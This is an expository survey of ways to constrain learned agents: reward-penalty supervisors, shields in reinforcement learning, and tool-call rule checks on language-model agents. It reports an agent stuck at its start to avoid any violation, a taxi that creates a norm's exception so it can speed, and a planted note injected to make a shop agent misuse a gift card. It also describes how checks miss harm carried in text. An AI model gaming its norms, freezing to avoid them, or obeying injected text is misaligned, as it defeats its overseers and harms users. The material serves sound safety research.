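The supervisor can use this result to filter the agent's actions or to train the agent. As a filter, it removes forbidden actions and lets the agent pick the best remaining one. If every action breaks some norm, it recommends those that break the norms least. In training, it instead penalizes the agent whenever the prover shows that the chosen action is forbidden. The agent learns two estimates for each action, one of future reward and one of future penalties. In one version, it keeps only the actions with the best penalty estimate, then chooses the one with the highest estimated reward.

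Designers often struggle to decide how large a penalty should be. In this setup, a policy counts as ethical if it does best on the penalty estimate, and Neufeld proved that the size of the penalty does not affect which policies qualify. Doubling every penalty doubles every estimate, so the ranking stays the same.

The tests used the arcade game Pac-Man. Under the norms, Pac-Man must be benevolent, eating a person is not benevolent, and eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person. Eating a ghost earns 200 points, so the norms conflict with the goal of scoring points. Neufeld trained agents for 9,000 games on a small board with one ghost and tested them over 1,000 games.

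| Training | Filter during test games | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | No | 68.5% | 441.71 | 0.851 |
| Reward and penalties | No | 82.0% | 433.74 | 0.142 |
| Reward only | Yes | 46.6% | 25.22 | 0 |
| Reward and penalties | Yes | 86.3% | 448.23 | 0.001 |

With the filter alone, the agent stopped eating ghosts but played badly, because it had learned a strategy that included eating them and the filter blocked those moves without training it to play differently. Penalties alone removed about five-sixths of the violations. Combining the two produced the best score and the most wins. The combined agent ate only one ghost in 1,000 games, when Pac-Man collided with it just as he ate the pellet that makes ghosts edible.

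The two uses of the supervisor are very different for an auditor. The filter stays in the finished agent, so an edit to the norms takes effect at the next move. With penalties alone, the norms affect only training, which produces an end-to-end agent. Editing the norms then changes nothing until someone retrains the agent.

Even retraining may not adapt an agent to new norms. In a larger maze with a blue ghost and an orange one, Neufeld added a norm that permitted eating the blue ghost. An agent trained with penalties under the new norms still avoided both, eating 0.018 blue ghosts per game. Its inputs counted nearby ghosts but did not record their colour, so it could not learn to treat the two differently. When Neufeld gave it separate inputs for each colour, it ate 0.813 blue ghosts and 0.020 orange ones per game. The filter did not need the new inputs, because the supervisor works out its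 facts from the game state itself. With the filter, an agent trained only on reward and using the original inputs ate 0.831 blue ghosts and no orange ones per game.

In this maze, an agent that gave strict priority to avoiding norm violations stayed at its starting point, where it could not break any norms.

### The Pinocchio pipeline

Someone has to write the exceptions to the rules, and people disagree about them. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) builds on Neufeld's agent but replaces the fixed rule base with a debate among software models of the stakeholders. In the paper's analogy, the learner is Pinocchio, who will do anything for a reward, and the stakeholder models act as Jiminy Cricket.

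A self-driving taxi might be subject to the norm "do not stop on the road". The taxi company's model supplies the argument that the vehicle is a taxi, which would defeat the norm. The police model supplies the counterargument that there is a parking space nearby, which defeats the company's argument and restores the norm. To settle the debate, the software accepts every argument that nothing attacks, rejects whatever those arguments attack, and repeats until nothing changes. If the norm still stands and the taxi has stopped on the road, the taxi has violated it. The software evaluates only the result, after the action, so the stakeholders do not have to argue about probabilities.

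The taxi then learns separate estimates of reward and violations. In a worked example with a limit of 50 km/h, it wants to pick up a customer:

| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| Drive to the parking space at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |
| Drive there at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive there at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |

The taxi discards the first two actions and drives at 50. Alcaraz also offers a version that allows a set amount of expected violation. In one test, a taxi that was allowed one violation took a shortcut across the pavement and earned more.

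In another simulated town, after two million training steps, the strict taxi earned the maximum reward of 140.5 without any violations. One exception to the speed limit applied when the taxi was carrying a passenger in the evening, and this version of the town had no penalty for delaying the pickup. The taxi therefore waited until evening to pick up the passenger and then drove fast. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance.

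A log of that taxi's violations would be empty. To catch the behaviour, an auditor would have to check whether the taxi had caused the exception itself. Alcaraz proposes having the agent learn this too, and making it a lower priority to avoid ignoring a norm after causing its exception than to avoid an outright violation, but a higher priority than earning reward.

The taxi no longer needs the stakeholder models after training, and Alcaraz suggests removing them to keep the stakeholders' information private. After an accident, investigators could reconnect them to find out which norms applied at the time. They could then determine whether the taxi broke one, but not why, because the taxi was acting on its learned estimates.

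The taxi trains with norms that an operator sometimes switches on or off, so an operator can still switch them after deployment. In tests, the taxi obeyed the speed limit when that norm was forced on. But no one can add a norm that the taxi never trained with.

### GRACE and the case against a single policy

Jahn and colleagues propose GRACE, an architecture that keeps its moral module in the finished agent. They start from what they call the flattening problem: a standard agent uses one policy, π, to pursue the goal, respect the norms and settle conflicts between them all at once.

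They allege four problems with leaving an agent's norms implicit in its policy. Nobody can inspect the grounds for a decision. The norms tend to fail in unfamiliar situations. People affected by a decision have no particular place to challenge it. And anyone who wants to verify the agent's morals has to verify the entire policy.

The complaints about challenge and verification follow fairly directly from having only one part. The claim about unfamiliar situations is a prediction about how systems behave, and Jahn and colleagues do not test it. GRACE could also fail in unfamiliar situations, since it must identify what is morally relevant before it can apply any rule. Jahn and colleagues also argue, on philosophical grounds, that moral and practical "oughts" are hard to merge into a single decision procedure. GRACE still has to combine them, and does so by deciding first what is permissible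 and then what is useful. Its advantage is that people can see this order and object to it.

At each step, three modules run in turn:

```
permitted types  =  MoralModule(observation)
proposed action  =  DecisionModule(permitted types, observation)
executed action  =  Guard(proposed action, permitted types, observation)
```

Each module has its own memory. The Moral Module must use explicit logic, while the Decision-Making Module, which contains the original agent, may be a neural network. When the Guard blocks a proposal, it can request another. In some settings, the Guard could be a shield, which is computed from a formal specification and a model of the environment.

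Each item on the list is a type of action, such as "protect the patient's location", that many different replies would satisfy. The Moral Module derives the list from default rules, following the philosopher John Horty's account of reasons. Under each rule, a certain kind of fact counts in favour of a certain type of action. If two rules conflict and one has priority, that one prevails.

### The therapy assistant, revised

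Jahn and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical AI therapy assistant. It starts with two rules, "protect private data" and "follow the patient's explicit wishes", and the second has priority. A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. The module classifies the location as private and finds no explicit wish, so the only type of action it permits is protecting the location, and the assistant does nothing.

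A human overseer objects that the agent should have reported a foreseeable risk. The module has no such rule, so it adds "report foreseeable harm" and ranks it above every rule that was active in the case, which here was only the privacy rule.

| Patient's message | Active rules | Permitted types |
|---|---|---|
| Plans self-harm in the park (before the revision) | Privacy | Protect the location |
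| The same message (after the revision) | Privacy, reporting | Report the risk |
| The same message, plus "please do not intervene" | Privacy, reporting, wishes | Report the risk, or follow the wish |

In the last case, reporting again overrides privacy, but it also conflicts with the patient's wish, and no priority rule settles that conflict. The module therefore permits either option, and the learned part chooses between them. It might do so by estimating how serious the danger is or how likely an intervention is to succeed. In the example, it chooses to call for help.

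That is the hardest moral decision in the example, and the language model makes it rather than the moral module. Swapping in a different language model could reverse the choice with every rule unchanged, so the module fails the holding-fixed test here. The design does let an auditor find such cases in advance by searching for lists that contain two incompatible types, since the learned part settles all of them.

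The gap is hard to close because overseers' objections can conflict. Suppose the assistant had followed the patient's wish and the overseer had objected. The same procedure would then rank reporting above wishes in every future case that counts as foreseeable harm. If another overseer later objected to a report about a patient's risky but harmless hobby, the procedure would require the opposite ranking, and a strict ordering cannot contain both. Somebody would then have to write narrower rules, such as separate ones for grave and minor risks. Jahn and colleagues acknowledge that the rules can only be as good as the feedback.

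The first message also shows a weakness in tracing faults by comparing the action with the permitted list. Doing nothing was permitted, so the module revised its rules. But the list also permitted much better actions, such as urging the patient to call a crisis line while protecting their location, so at least some of the fault lay with the learned part. The procedure cannot record that and would keep correcting the rules.

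### Does this action count as reporting a risk?

All of this depends on matching concrete actions to types of action, which Jahn and colleagues call the interface challenge. The assistant's individual steps are things like dialing a number or producing some words, and the Guard has to determine whether they count as "reporting a risk".

In the example, the Guard checks whether the number the assistant wants to dial is an emergency number. This check would catch a misdialled call, but it would also reject a call to the patient's psychiatrist and accept a call in which the assistant never mentions the park. GRACE defines a type over a whole course of action and its effects, so whether a report has taken place depends partly on what happens after the call begins, but the Guard has to run its check before then. Jahn and colleagues accept that this check may be "probabilistic at best" in some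 settings.

A probabilistic check adds a moral choice that is not in the Moral Module. Suppose the Guard requires 90% confidence that an action fits a permitted type. The assistant proposes a call with an 80% chance of reaching someone who understands the danger, so the Guard blocks it. The Guard allows the assistant to do nothing, because that is certain to respect the patient's wish. The patient gets no help because of the confidence threshold, even though the overseers' rules have not changed. Any such threshold will tend to favour inaction, since it is easier to be sure that an agent left something alone than that it achieved something.

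The problem gets worse when the action is text. If the assistant writes to the patient's sister, "It might be good to check in today", no simple rule about words can settle whether that is a report. The Guard would probably need a neural judge, a trained model that decides whether the text fits the type and can get it wrong. Jahn and colleagues allow neural components for interpreting observations, provided that the core remains symbolic. The Moral Module has the same difficulty with incoming messages, because something must first decide whether a message describes a foreseeable harm or is a bitter joke. An auditor can read the rule "report foreseeable harm" and still not know which messages will trigger it or which replies will satisfy it.

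Pac-Man avoids both difficulties. The game state records where the ghost is, and moving into its square while it is edible counts as eating it. The supervisor's filter worked so well in large part because of this exactness, which a therapy assistant would not have.

There is still little evidence for GRACE itself. The 2026 paper illustrates it with the therapy scenario and points to two proofs of concept by Lisa Dargasz, one of the paper's authors, for a reinforcement-learning agent and for language models, but gives no test results for either. Jahn and colleagues are building a full version and plan to measure how much the moral guidance reduces performance and how reliably the agent follows its norms. It would also help to know how often the Guard blocks actions that people independently judge to fit a permitted type, and how often it allows actions that they judge not to fit.

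## How does a shield restrict a learned policy, and what does it guarantee?

Neufeld's filter for Pac-Man rejects an action that would break a norm at that moment, which is sometimes too late. For example, a robot three steps from its dock with one step's worth of charge has not run empty yet, but it will, whatever it does next. Preventing this requires intervening several steps earlier, as a shield does. Before the agent starts, a program uses a model of the environment to find the states from which the requirement can still be met. The shield then blocks every action that could lead out of those states.

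In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues took the idea of a shield from earlier work on enforcing rules on running systems and adapted it to reinforcement learning. Computing the shield does not involve the learned policy.

### A shield for a robot with a battery

Suppose a robot has charge k and is d steps from its dock. It can move one step outward, wait, or move one step home, and each action uses one unit of charge. The dock recharges it. The robot must never run out of charge away from the dock.

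The designer first writes the requirement in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "at every step":

```
G (charge = 0 -> at_dock)
```

This requirement is a safety property, meaning that any violation can be detected after a finite number of steps. Shielding works only for safety properties. "Deliver the parcel within 50 steps" is one, because by step 50 it is clear whether the robot has failed. "Eventually deliver the parcel" is not, because however long the robot has taken, it might still deliver the parcel later.

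Software then translates the formula into an automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states that follows the run one step at a time. The battery rule needs two states, "no violation so far" and "violated", and the automaton can never leave the second. A rule about timing needs more states because the automaton has to count steps.

The designer also writes an abstract model of the environment that keeps only what matters for the requirement, leaving out the parcel, the furniture and the reward. Here a state is a pair (k, d), and the actions lead to (k − 1, d + 1), (k − 1, d) or (k − 1, d − 1). The model may include events that never happen in reality, but it must include every relevant event that can happen.

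The algorithm combines the automaton and the model into a game. The agent chooses actions, and the environment, treated as an opponent, chooses among the outcomes that the model permits. The winning region W is the set of states from which the agent can meet the requirement forever, whatever the environment chooses. To find W, the algorithm deletes every state with k = 0 and d > 0, then repeatedly deletes every state in which each action could lead to a deleted one. For example, it deletes (1, 2) because even a step home leads to (0, 1), and then (2, 3) because a step home leads to (1, 2). When no more states can be deleted, the remaining states are those with k ≥ d.

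The finished shield allows an action only if every state it could lead to is in W:

| State (k, d) | Outward | Wait | Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 3) | (4, 4), allowed | (4, 3), allowed | (4, 2), allowed |
| (4, 3) | (3, 4), blocked | (3, 3), allowed | (3, 2), allowed |
| (3, 3) | (2, 4), blocked | (2, 3), blocked | (2, 2), allowed |

In this model each action has one outcome, so the opponent never has a choice. The opponent does have a choice in Alshiekh and colleagues' example of a hot-water tank, which must hold more than 0 and less than 100 litres. An open valve adds between 1 and 2 litres a second, and users draw between 0 and 1. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for three seconds. In the worst case, opening it adds 6 litres, so the shield forbids opening it above 93 litres. This limit isn't written in the requirement, but anyone can check it by redoing the calculation.

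### Offering safe actions or correcting unsafe ones

A preemptive shield acts before the policy and gives it a list of safe actions to choose from. At (4, 3), the list is "wait" and "home". A post-posed shield acts after the policy has chosen and replaces an unsafe action, such as "outward" at (4, 3), with a safe one. The policy can also output a ranking of actions, and the shield then executes the highest-ranked safe one.

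Correction suits an already trained policy, since the policy doesn't need an input for the list. The designer also decides which action replaces a rejected one. In the basic construction this choice is arbitrary, so if the policy selects the outward move, the robot might wait or go home instead, depending only on the order in which a programmer listed the actions. Both versions of the shield enforce the battery rule.

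### The guarantee and its assumptions

Let f(s) be the part of the state s that the shield observes, and φ the requirement. If the run starts in W and the model covers everything the environment can do, then every run s₀a₀s₁a₁… that the environment, the policy and the shield can produce together satisfies

(f(s₀), a₀)(f(s₁), a₁)… ⊨ φ

where ⊨ means "satisfies". The proof is an induction. The run starts in W, every state in W has at least one allowed action, and an allowed action leads only to states in W, none of which violates φ. The policy does not appear in the argument, so the guarantee holds equally for a well-trained network, an untrained one and one that somebody has sabotaged.

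Alshiekh and colleagues also prove minimal interference, meaning that the shield blocks an action only if some environment consistent with the model and the run so far would make that action dangerous whatever the agent did afterwards. A more exact model might therefore let the shield block fewer actions.

The guarantee holds only if the model covers what can happen. Suppose a thick carpet makes some steps use two units instead of the one the model assumes. The robot at (3, 3) takes the only action the shield allows, a step home, and arrives at (1, 2) with too little left to get back. The shield worked as designed, but its model did not include the carpet. If the model had allowed for carpet everywhere, the safe states would have been those with k ≥ 2d, and the robot would have turned back sooner.

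In the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, once the environment does something the model rules out, the game counts as won and moves to a "paradise state", in which every action is allowed. A robot at (7, 3) that lost two units of charge on one step home would be at (5, 2). It would still have ample charge to reach the dock, but its shield would no longer block any action. This convention makes sense in a proof, where the guarantee applies only within the model, but it is a poor way to run a robot. An auditor should ask what the installed system does when the environment departs from the model.

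Sensor errors can also break the guarantee. If the robot has 3 units of charge but its gauge shows 4, the shield will let it wait when it is three steps from the dock, and it will run out of charge on the way back. The shield must also stay in place after training. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, found that most policies trained with a shield behaved less safely once it was removed than policies trained without one.

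### From the first experiments to a benchmark

The 2017 experiments were small, covering two grid worlds, a simulated car circling a block, the water tank and the Atari game *Seaquest*. Computing a shield took at most two seconds in every case where Alshiekh and colleagues report the time. The shielded car never hit a wall, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. Shielded agents also learned faster in most of the tests.

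In *Seaquest*, the shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out and stopped it from surfacing with plenty of oxygen and no rescued divers. It prevented all violations without changing the score. The network played from the screen image, but the shield got the depth, oxygen and number of divers directly from the game's internal state. A shield on a real submarine would have to rely on instruments for this information.

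Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, surveyed what followed. Their search returned 620 papers, of which 47 described methods with hard safety guarantees during both training and use. The survey sorts these methods by what they do to the agent's actions. Suppose a policy can steer anywhere between −30° and 30°, only angles between −10° and 10° are safe, and the policy asks for 24°:

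| Method | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Replacement | Steers at a random safe angle, or at a fixed fallback such as 0° |
| Projection | Steers at 10°, the closest safe angle |
| Masking | Steers at 8°, because the policy's whole range now maps onto the safe range |

When the agent chooses from a short list of actions, masking removes the unsafe ones. For continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues proposed the rescaling in the table, which also changes harmless requests, for example from 6° to 2°.

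They compared the three methods on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a drone that moves in a vertical plane, with five learning algorithms and ten random seeds for each. None of the protected agents violated the safety limits, while the unprotected ones did so even after their training had levelled off. On the drone task, replacement earned the most reward on average and intervened less often than projection. Deducting a small penalty from the reward at each intervention improved results further, and replacement and projection then outperformed the average unprotected agent. Projection sometimes failed because rounding errors left the program unable to find a solution, so it needed a fallback.

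Krasowski and colleagues acknowledge that two stabilisation tasks are weak evidence for ranking the methods, but the choice of method affects what an auditor can see. With replacement or projection, a log can store both the action the policy requested and the action the agent took, so a policy that repeatedly requests unsafe actions produces a long list of corrections. If the policy can choose only from a list of safe actions, the log contains no such evidence unless someone also records the scores the policy gave to the excluded actions.

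### Allowing a small risk

Where wheels can slip, an absolute guarantee may be impossible, or possible only for a robot that hardly moves. Probabilistic shields accept a small risk instead. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of action a in state s as

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s, a, s′) · V(s′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′. P is the probability of reaching s′, and V(s′) is the lowest probability of a later violation that any policy could achieve from there. The shield allows an action if its risk is at most a threshold δ. If no action qualifies, it allows the least risky one.

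Computing this for every state takes time and memory. Könighofer and colleagues instead compute it during the run, and only for the next k steps. They tested it on a two-player version of the game *Snake*, where the shield calculates while the snake travels between junctions. With a horizon of 15 steps, a simple learning agent won 96 of 100 games with the shield and 54 without it. However, the snake can still enter a trap that closes at step 16, beyond the shield's horizon.

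A 5% threshold also limits only the risk of each action, so the risk over a whole trip can be much higher. Suppose a robot can take a shortcut with a 4% chance of a crash, and drive safely afterwards. The shield allows it. If the robot takes ten such shortcuts, its chance of crashing is 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or about 34%. Pranger and Könighofer write that their shields provably enforce the threshold, but their definition applies it to one action at a time. An auditor who takes the "0.05" in the settings for the risk of the whole trip will badly misjudge that risk.

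Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) studied shields that limit the total risk in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*. They proved that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments in which no shield can both be safe and leave every safe policy alone. A shield can do both when the limit is zero.

The proof is a small example. A fair coin sends a robot into the left or the right corridor. Each corridor has a ramp, where the robot is certain to fall, and a staircase it can manage. The safety requirement is that the robot falls with probability at most 0.5. A policy that takes the ramp only on the left is acceptable, and so is one that takes it only on the right, but a policy that takes the ramp in either corridor always falls. When the robot heads for the left ramp, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done on the right. Allowing both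 ramps would permit the policy that always falls, and blocking either one would interfere with an acceptable policy.

Someone therefore has to decide which acceptable policies the shield will rule out. Heck and colleagues build shields that allow as much as possible while keeping the probability of reaching a bad state within the limit. They build them from records of what agents tried to do, and the resulting shield depends on the order in which the builder adds those records. In a simulated drone delivery task, an agent trained only for reward reached a bad state with probability 0.24, above the limit of 0.2.

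| Shield | Probability of a bad state | Share of actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Classical, no avoidable risk | 0 | 21% |
| Threshold on each action | 0.24 | 100% |
| New shield, built from a log in advance | 0.20 | 66% |
| New shield, built during use | 0.16 | 54% |

The per-action threshold had no effect here and failed to meet the limit. The new shields met it and were far more permissive than the classical one, but they are harder to inspect because their decisions depend on history. The battery shield always makes the same decision at (4, 3), while one of the new shields may allow a risky action on one visit to a position and block it on another because the agent arrived by a different route.

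### When nobody knows the probabilities

These calculations need the true probabilities, which designers rarely have. If a robot slips twice in 100 trials, the best single estimate is 2%, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from 0.2% to 7.0%. With 20 slips in 1,000 trials, the estimate is the same but the interval narrows to 1.2%–3.1%. A cautious designer with a 5% limit would forbid the move in the first case and permit it in the second.

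In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) sample each action in each state, compute an interval for every transition probability, and build a shield that assumes the worst values inside the intervals. The shield tracks a violation budget, which starts at p, the permitted probability of a violation. With each action, the agent also assigns a budget to every state that might come next. The shield accepts the action and these budgets only if the expected next budget, under the worst-case probabilities, does not exceed the remaining budget.

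The budget avoids the problem with the two corridors by making the agent commit in advance. Before the coin lands, the agent must assign its budget of 0.5, giving 1 to the left and 0 to the right, the reverse, or something in between. The shield then needs no assumption about what the policy would have done in the other corridor.

A shield is sound if every policy that obeys it keeps the probability of a violation at or below p for all transition probabilities in the intervals. It is optimal if, for every safe policy, some policy that obeys the shield earns at least as much reward. Soundness requires a starting state from which the limit p can be met even in the worst case. Optimality also requires that the shield's internal bound on the risk be exact and that the simplified model not merge histories that differ in ways that matter. If the bound is inexact, the reward may fall short, but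 the theorem limits by how much.

Both properties concern the intervals, so they carry over to the real environment only if the intervals contain the true probabilities. In the tests, the intervals did so with 95% confidence, so the chance of a violation is at most p with that same confidence. The agent may still be unable to reach the optimal policy for the real environment, but the gap between that policy and the best one it can reach closes as samples accumulate.

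The tests used two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world with bombs and Pac-Man, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. The robust shields met the required safety level wherever the researchers could build them. Shields that treated the single estimates as exact often missed it with small and moderate samples, though the agents using them often earned high rewards. With too few samples in a slippery version of Pac-Man, the intervals were so wide that no robust shield could exist. This result is useful because the designer can see that more data is needed before deployment. The method assumes a simulator in which someone can try every action in every state, including the dangerous ones. It also requires knowing which transitions are possible, or the smallest probability that a possible one can have.

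### What an auditor can check without opening the network

In the software that Pranger and Könighofer released, a designer can specify a shield in a few lines. One of their examples sets the threshold to 0.05 and the property to `Pmin=? [ F<=15 "unsafe" ]`, the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state within 15 steps. An auditor can see from this line that the shield does not account for anything beyond step 15. The model is a text file that defines "unsafe" and lists what each action can do. A short function translates the agent's observations into states of the model. It deserves as much attention as the rest, because a mistake there makes the shield evaluate actions from the wrong state.

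For the requirement it covers, a shield passes both tests for a module that governs. If the owner decides that the battery robot must always get home with one unit of charge to spare, the safe states become those with k ≥ d + 1, and the robot may no longer wait at (4, 3). The owner has to recompute the shield but doesn't have to retrain the network. The guarantee also holds if the owner replaces the network. Faults are easier to trace too, because if the robot runs out of charge, the owner can tell from the log whether it took a blocked action, the gauge was wrong, or a step used more charge than the model allowed.

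Few agents have a suitable model, however. Pranger and Könighofer report that reinforcement learning researchers have rarely used shields, partly because writing a model takes effort and expertise. Their own software can handle only small state spaces. The largest model in the tests by Heck and colleagues has about 87,000 states, which is enough for a grid but not for a hospital full of people. The designer must therefore choose what to leave out of the model, and the proof does not cover anything left out.

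Safety limits are also only a small part of what people mean by values. Krasowski and colleagues found that recent work mostly covers two kinds of requirement: keeping a system stable, and reaching a goal without entering a forbidden area. A designer can add "never come within a metre of a wheelchair" if the robot can detect wheelchairs. But "do not make patients feel like a nuisance" has no obvious set of unsafe states, and a value such as kindness requires more than avoiding its worst violations.

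At (5, 3) the shield allows all three actions, and the network chooses among them. If the network has learned that short trips earn more reward per unit of charge, it will deliver medicines to the ward nearest the dock first every day, and the farthest ward will wait. The shield won't block this because the robot never runs out of charge.

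## Which values can be enforced by rule checks on language-model agents?

A shield needs a model of everything its environment can do, and nobody has such a model for an agent that reads email, searches a customer database and issues refunds. Designers of language-model agents usually check one tool call at a time instead. A tool call is a structured request that the language model writes, such as `refund(order=812, amount=40)`, and a check can run before ordinary software carries it out.

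A symbolic check is a rule, written in code or logic, that decides whether an agent's tool call may go ahead. It always returns the same answer for the same inputs. A neural judge, such as a second language model, can apply vaguer rules but makes mistakes. Many systems combine the two.

### From proposed call to verdict

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed a small language for such rules. One of their examples concerns an assistant that can move money:

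```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The trigger is the event that activates the rule, here an attempted transfer. The check is a condition, and the exclamation mark means "not". If the recipient is not a family member, the software pauses and asks the user. Other rules stop the agent, run a prepared action, or tell the language model to examine its plan and choose again. In the last case, the model still makes the decision, so an auditor has to read the `enforce` line as well as the condition.

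Somebody also has to write the function that checks each condition. In tests with an agent controlling a household robot, one rule let it pour water only onto listed objects that may get wet, such as houseplants. With rules of this kind, the agent completed no hazardous task in any of ten categories, while its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of the dangers in the test set, so people who have to anticipate the dangers themselves would probably do worse. Rules that OpenAI's o1 model wrote from a sample of cases caught 87% of the risky programs in the remaining cases. A condition can also be too broad. One rule flagged 24 programs for the way they unpacked stored data, and the researchers judged all 24 harmless.

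In *LeanGuard*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) built a more elaborate system on the same pattern. In their main example, an online shop's agent handles an exchange that will cost the customer extra. The data it reads contains a planted note, which claims that the customer has already approved and tells the agent to charge a particular gift card. The agent then proposes the exchange using that card.

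LeanGuard intercepts the call before it reaches the shop's software. A program called an adapter then collects evidence from the shop's database, such as who owns the order and which payment methods are on the account, and from a journal of earlier events. Text the agent has read or written never counts as evidence, so the note has no effect. The customer owns the order, but the journal contains no confirmation and the gift card is not on the account. LeanGuard denies the call and returns the names of the failed rules, with a hint to ask the customer.

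The agent asks the customer to confirm the exchange, the customer does so on a screen the agent does not control, and the corrected call goes through. The confirmation covers that exact exchange and works only once. If the agent later changed the item, it would need a new confirmation.

The verdict combines several kinds of rule:

```
allow  =  at least one permit applies
          and every requirement holds
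          and no prohibition applies
          and no rule failed to evaluate
```

The last line deals with missing data. Suppose a shop refuses refunds on cancelled orders, and an order has no recorded status. A carelessly written program would pay the refund because the status is not "cancelled", whereas LeanGuard would refuse it.

The rules are written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Sankar and colleagues proved that LeanGuard's verdict always matches the formal meaning of its rules. The proof cannot show that the rules express what the shop wants, so people reviewed that by hand. The rules for three businesses take up only 583 lines, so an auditor could read them all.

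The proof also does not guarantee that the evidence is true. In the tests, a language model simulated the confirmation screen and sometimes recorded consent incorrectly, so LeanGuard applied an exact rule to false information.

### Every relevant action has to pass the check

LeanGuard's guarantee holds only if the evidence is accurate and every consequential call passes through the monitor. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* makes anyone who installs its Datalog rules responsible for meeting the same two conditions. Users can accidentally break the second condition, called complete mediation.

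Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, lets users write rules that allow certain commands to run without approval. The rule `Bash(python:*)` allows any Python program, and a Python program can delete files or open a network connection. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in June 2026 about 43% of active command-line users had rules of this kind, and another 5% had allowed every shell command. An auditor could find a careful rule against deleting files in the same settings, but it would offer little protection. Claude Code's auto mode, in which a neural judge reviews commands in place of the user, ignores such broad rules so that the commands they allow still go to the judge.

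LeanGuard is stricter and blocks any call whose effect it cannot determine, including general shell commands. This closes the gap, but the agent loses some of its most useful tools. Complete mediation limits an agent much less when it has a dozen narrow tools, such as "look up a booking".

Harm can also get past the check in messages to the customer, which LeanGuard does not examine because they are not tool calls. Sankar and colleagues tested agents against malicious instructions, and 289 attacks succeeded despite LeanGuard. In none of those runs did LeanGuard allow a call that changed records. The harm was in the agent's text, which misstated a bill, made a false claim about company policy, or gave a manipulated diagnosis. A check on tool calls therefore misses most of the conduct relevant to a value such as honesty.

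### How many requirements can people write as rules?

Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, began by reviewing 80 benchmarks for the safety and security of tool-using agents. They looked at what each benchmark requires of the agent:

| Requirements in the benchmark | Number of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 49 (61%) |
| Only broad goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe" | 19 (24%) |
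| Verifiable rules | 7 (9%) |
| Unclear | 5 (6%) |

85% of the benchmarks state no verifiable requirement, and an agent can fail them by breaking an unwritten rule. One benchmark requires agents to refuse to forge a passport, but they are never told that safety comes before obedience. Few people would object to that requirement, but common sense is a poor guide in less obvious cases, such as those involving privacy. One benchmark requires an agent always to ask before it shares private information, while another requires it to judge whether the social setting is suitable for sharing it. A third requires the agent to refuse to answer a question about a sales lead on privacy grounds in one task, but to answer an almost identical question in another.

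Of the seven benchmarks with verifiable rules, five have rules that apply across all their tasks, and all five concern agents with a fixed job. Hong and colleagues chose two of them: τ²-bench, from which they took the airline customer service tasks, and CAR-bench, which tests a voice assistant in a car. They added MedAgentBench, which tests an assistant for medical records. It had no safety rules, so they used language models to write some. They then classified each requirement by whether code could enforce it:

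| Benchmark | Requirements | Enforceable by symbolic checks |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (airline) | 51 | 42 (82%) |
| CAR-bench | 18 | 17 (94%) |
| MedAgentBench | 57 | 34 (60%) |
| All three | 126 | 93 (74%) |

Of the 93 enforceable requirements, 88 (95%) need only simple checks. The most common kind compares a call with the database, for example to confirm that the customer cancelling a ticket owns it. Other simple checks reject calls in the wrong format, have code rather than the model ask for confirmation, or show a fixed message after an action. The remaining five requirements, all medical, need rules about the order of events or a way to track where information came from.

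The share is lower in medicine, where mistakes can matter most, than the overall 74%. The overall figure also counts a rule about formats the same as a rule about medical judgement. Even rules that code could enforce in principle must be written by someone who knows the subject. Hong and colleagues did not implement ten of the medical rules because they lacked the expertise, for example about which dosage units suit which drugs.

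The 33 requirements that could not be enforced by rule checks fall into four groups. Some concern tone, such as a medical assistant's duty to stay neutral. Others forbid the agent to make things up. Some set the order of a conversation, such as asking for the customer's details before the details of the trip. The rest need common sense. For example, an airline agent may offer compensation only if the customer explicitly asks for it, which requires judging what counts as asking.

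Hong and colleagues point out that designers can sometimes rewrite such a requirement. For example, designers could block the compensation tools until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". Code can check that easily, but the rule would turn away a stranded passenger who writes "Will you pay for my hotel?" The airline could guarantee that the agent follows this rule, but the rule is different from the original requirement and harsher. An auditor should therefore compare the code with the original requirement as well as with the agent's conduct.

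### Do checks stop agents from finishing their work?

Hong and colleagues then ran agents with and without the checks. In every run, the model had all the rules in its prompt.

| Benchmark and model | Runs with a violation, no checks | Tasks completed, no checks | Tasks completed, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| τ²-bench, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| CAR-bench, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
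| MedAgentBench, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

With the checks on, no run contained a violation, because the researchers counted as violations only what the checks would block. Without the checks, 52% of GPT-4o's runs and 20% of GPT-5's contained violations, although the researchers could not classify another 10% of GPT-5's runs. GPT-5's rate on the medical tasks rose to 62% when simulated users tried to talk it into breaking a rule. Both models are now old, and newer ones may well break fewer rules, but even a rate of 1% would mean 100 runs with violations in every 10,000.

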